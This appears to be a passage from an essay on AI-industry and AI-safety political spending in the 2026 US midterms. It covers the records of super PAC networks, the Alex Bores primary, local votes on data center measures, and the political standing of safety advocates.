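These totals don't measure the AI industry's full influence on the election. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, report that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz contributed $116 million, mainly to Republicans, and most of it is not counted in the AI totals. AI industry money also went to both sides. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm, according to The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* In that article, Colin McGlynn of Demand Progress Action said he would rather none of these groups existed, but that he preferred "some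 money on the side of being ready to regulate AI". McGlynn, a campaign finance reformer, might have been expected to attack Public First as a rich company's project, so his grudging support is a small sign that criticism of a group's funding carries less weight when the other side's donors look worse.

| Network | What it wanted | Result | What complicates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First | Binding rules for the leading AI companies | 10 of its 17 congressional candidates won | Its Democrats won, and most of its Republicans lost |
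| Leading the Future | Light federal rules in place of state laws | 41 of its 48 candidates won, with two races still uncalled when the count appeared | Many held safe seats, and it lost the three competitive general election races it picked |
| Tomorrow Together | To defeat candidates it linked to the AI industry | All 6 of its targets lost | All were Republicans in a very good year for Democrats |
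| Guardrails Alliance | To make AI industry money toxic | All 5 of its general election targets lost | Four were Republicans, and one was also on Tomorrow Together's list |

Leading the Future has the best-looking record, but it is probably the least informative, because a group can raise its success rate by backing candidates who were going to win anyway. White (2026) shows this in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* with the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake, which backed winners in all 74 races where its candidate was the favorite but in only 10 of the 18 that were competitive. The candidates also did not always share the donor's aims. For example, Leading the Future spent $200,000 on Nathaniel Moran, who co-sponsored an AI Kill Switch Act.

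The network's largest general election bet was on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, which Trump had carried by 18 points. A super PAC linked to the network spent $4.8 million on the race, according to Miller and colleagues. Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. It quotes Public First calling the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", although Public First had itself backed several of the losing Republicans.

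### The defeat of Alex Bores

The safety side had suffered its clearest loss in June, in a Democratic congressional primary in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state legislator who wrote New York's RAISE Act, lost to another state legislator, Micah Lasher. The act requires developers of the most capable models to publish their safety protocols and disclose safety breaches. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores, and Public First spent $15 million for him, according to NDTV Profit.

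The losing network outspent its rival by nearly two to one, so a lack of money does not explain its defeat. Voters may have disliked seeing one group of AI donors fight another, or resented Bores's backers, but nobody has published evidence of either. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode AI, pointed out that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future entered the race, so the attack may have made him better known. Encode had campaigned for laws like the RAISE Act, which gave it reason to prefer this reading.

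The loss also did little damage to the policy. Lasher co-sponsored the RAISE Act, supports a moratorium on data centers and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Safety advocates lost their best-informed candidate in the race, but Leading the Future spent $8 million on it and the winner holds similar views. Its spending may still discourage legislators elsewhere from introducing AI bills.

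### The populists' perfect record

Gage counts eleven successes in eleven attempts for Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance combined. Both groups targeted Jon Husted, a Republican senator from Ohio, so they had ten different targets. Gage warns that Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the groups' money from the national swing.

The amounts suggest that the money usually played a small part. In October, Tomorrow Together announced only $4 million in spending across six races. According to White, the cryptocurrency industry spent $64 million in Ohio alone to keep Sherrod Brown out of the Senate. Brown beat Husted anyway, so it is hard to credit a share of $4 million with Husted's defeat. Brown's criticism of data centers may have helped more, since candidates can spread a message that a super PAC only repeats.

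Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic member of Congress from California, is the most interesting target because a swing away from Republicans cannot explain his defeat. Leading the Future's Democratic arm had endorsed him but given him no money. But he was one candidate, and without polling in his district, his AI ties are only one possible reason for his loss.

In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, though several other issues ranked higher. According to NDTV Profit, two-thirds of voters in the same poll thought AI would do society more harm than good. The Center for AI Safety reports that some people in the industry read the election as a verdict on Trump. That probably explains the size of the Democratic victory, but it doesn't explain why so many winning candidates thought attacking the industry would help them.

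Voters expressed their views more directly in local votes on data center measures. Gage counts 40 defeats for the industry in 41 votes across ten states, with its only win in Harwood, North Dakota. The Center for AI Safety counts 44 defeats in 45 votes, including only those with completed counts. The totals probably differ because the two sources stopped counting on different days or defined "data center measure" differently.

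The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) points out that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio, so about half of the apparent national wave came from one state. Some measures imposed bans or moratoriums, while others only required approval or changed zoning rules. The Cato Institute favors light regulation and had reason to play the results down, but its point about Ohio is correct and is a stronger objection than the arithmetic. The campaigns were mostly about noise, the environment and electricity bills, so the results are weak evidence about support for rules on frontier models.

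### Did the charges cause the losses?

Charges of arrogance and exclusion don't seem to explain why the Trump administration turned against AI safety. Ethics researchers had made those charges against safety advocates for years, and few people accused them of being a billionaire's project, yet they fared no better with the administration. Smith (2026), in *The Trump Administration's AI Policy Framework Has an Ideology*, found that the administration's legislative recommendations of March 2026 included preemption of state laws and left out algorithmic bias, discrimination, transparency, environmental effects and privacy for anyone but children. Sacks had already dismissed state laws against algorithmic discrimination as "ideological meddling".

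The administration thus opposed both groups, calling ethics researchers "woke" and safety advocates a cult. This is strong evidence that its opposition had other causes and that the charges mostly gave it a way to express that opposition. The comparison is imperfect because the two camps wanted different laws and had different allies, but the conclusion fits the timing of the September attacks. It also fits Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047, for which he gave reasons unrelated to arrogance.

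The charges can still hurt safety advocates, because an administration that wants to ignore a warning can do so more easily if the people giving it have an odd philosophy, a donor in prison and friends at the company that would benefit. Leicht's report that officials dismissed advice they could trace to safety donors is the most direct evidence that the charges reduced advocates' access, though it comes from a single observer who opposes movement-building. According to Transformer, a former Biden official told Politico that people in Washington "think EAs are the devil". If so, some of the harm occurred while Democrats were in power, through meetings that never happened and allies who did not return calls. Such harm is hard to detect in voting records, so its absence there is weak evidence that it was small.

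Polls could help, but no pollster seems to have published a question on whether people trust AI safety groups. Pollsters ask about the danger of AI, the need for rules and the AI companies. The 63% who see at least a moderate risk of destruction may distrust everyone who has warned them about it. In a simple experiment, researchers could describe the same bill to three random groups of voters, telling the first that effective altruists support it, the second that unions do, and the third nothing about its supporters. If support were lower than in the third group only among voters told about effective altruists, the reputation of effective altruism would be reducing support for the bill. Testing congressional staff would be harder but more useful, because most staff who work on technology can probably define effective altruism and few voters could.

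The charge of elitist funding may have had an effect, but mostly on the industry. Hashim and Irwin report that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, withdrew a $25 million donation to Leading the Future after a backlash from OpenAI's staff. The Democratic donor Ron Conway came to regret giving to it, according to his spokesman. These losses are larger and better documented than any that safety groups suffered from the same complaint in 2026.

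### Whose gains?

Safety advocates can claim some of the election results as their own. Public First, whose network exists to prevent catastrophe, helped elect Wiener, the author of SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel of Colorado to the House. Rutinel's best-known AI law, which he helped write in 2024, deals mainly with the ethics camp's concern, discrimination by systems that influence decisions about jobs, loans and housing. Both kinds of regulation therefore gained an advocate in the House.

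Public First also wanted AI safety to have support in both parties. Pete Ricketts of Nebraska kept his Senate seat with its backing, but other Republicans it supported, including Carlos De La Cruz in Texas and Rhett Marques in Alabama, lost. Safety advocates now have more Democratic allies than they had planned to rely on, but a Republican president will still sign or veto any bill. Most Republicans in competitive races lost on election night, so the results don't prove that recruiting Republicans was a mistake.

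The data center votes were mostly the work of local residents, and the anger at technology companies came mostly from populists. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits opposition to data centers with helping to shape key races as Democrats won Congress. Miller and colleagues found that both AI networks had largely stopped supporting candidates directly by the general election. Most of the campaigning on AI that voters saw therefore came from candidates and local groups, with little from safety organizations.

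The populists and the safety networks also don't always support the same candidates. In a North Carolina primary in March, a Public First super PAC spent more than $1.6 million to protect Representative Valerie Foushee from Nida Allam, a progressive challenger. Progressives who remember that race may not see Public First's money as support for their side.

Some of the strongest support for the safety agenda came from the left of the Democratic Party. Three weeks before the vote, Abdul El-Sayed, the senator-elect from Michigan, called for a ban on superintelligent AI, describing the issue as "the existential crisis of our time". The Center for AI Safety notes that the new members who favor measures as strong as a pause tend to be progressives. Despite safety advocates' years of access to AI companies and officials, few politicians had been willing to take such positions, although it is unclear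 how much people in the safety movement influenced El-Sayed's view.

Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, said the new majority must protect Americans' "jobs, freedom, and lives from AI billionaires". Senator Ed Markey promised AI companies so many subpoenas that they would need to plant new forests. Neither man made an exception for Anthropic, which had paid for much of the safety side's campaign.
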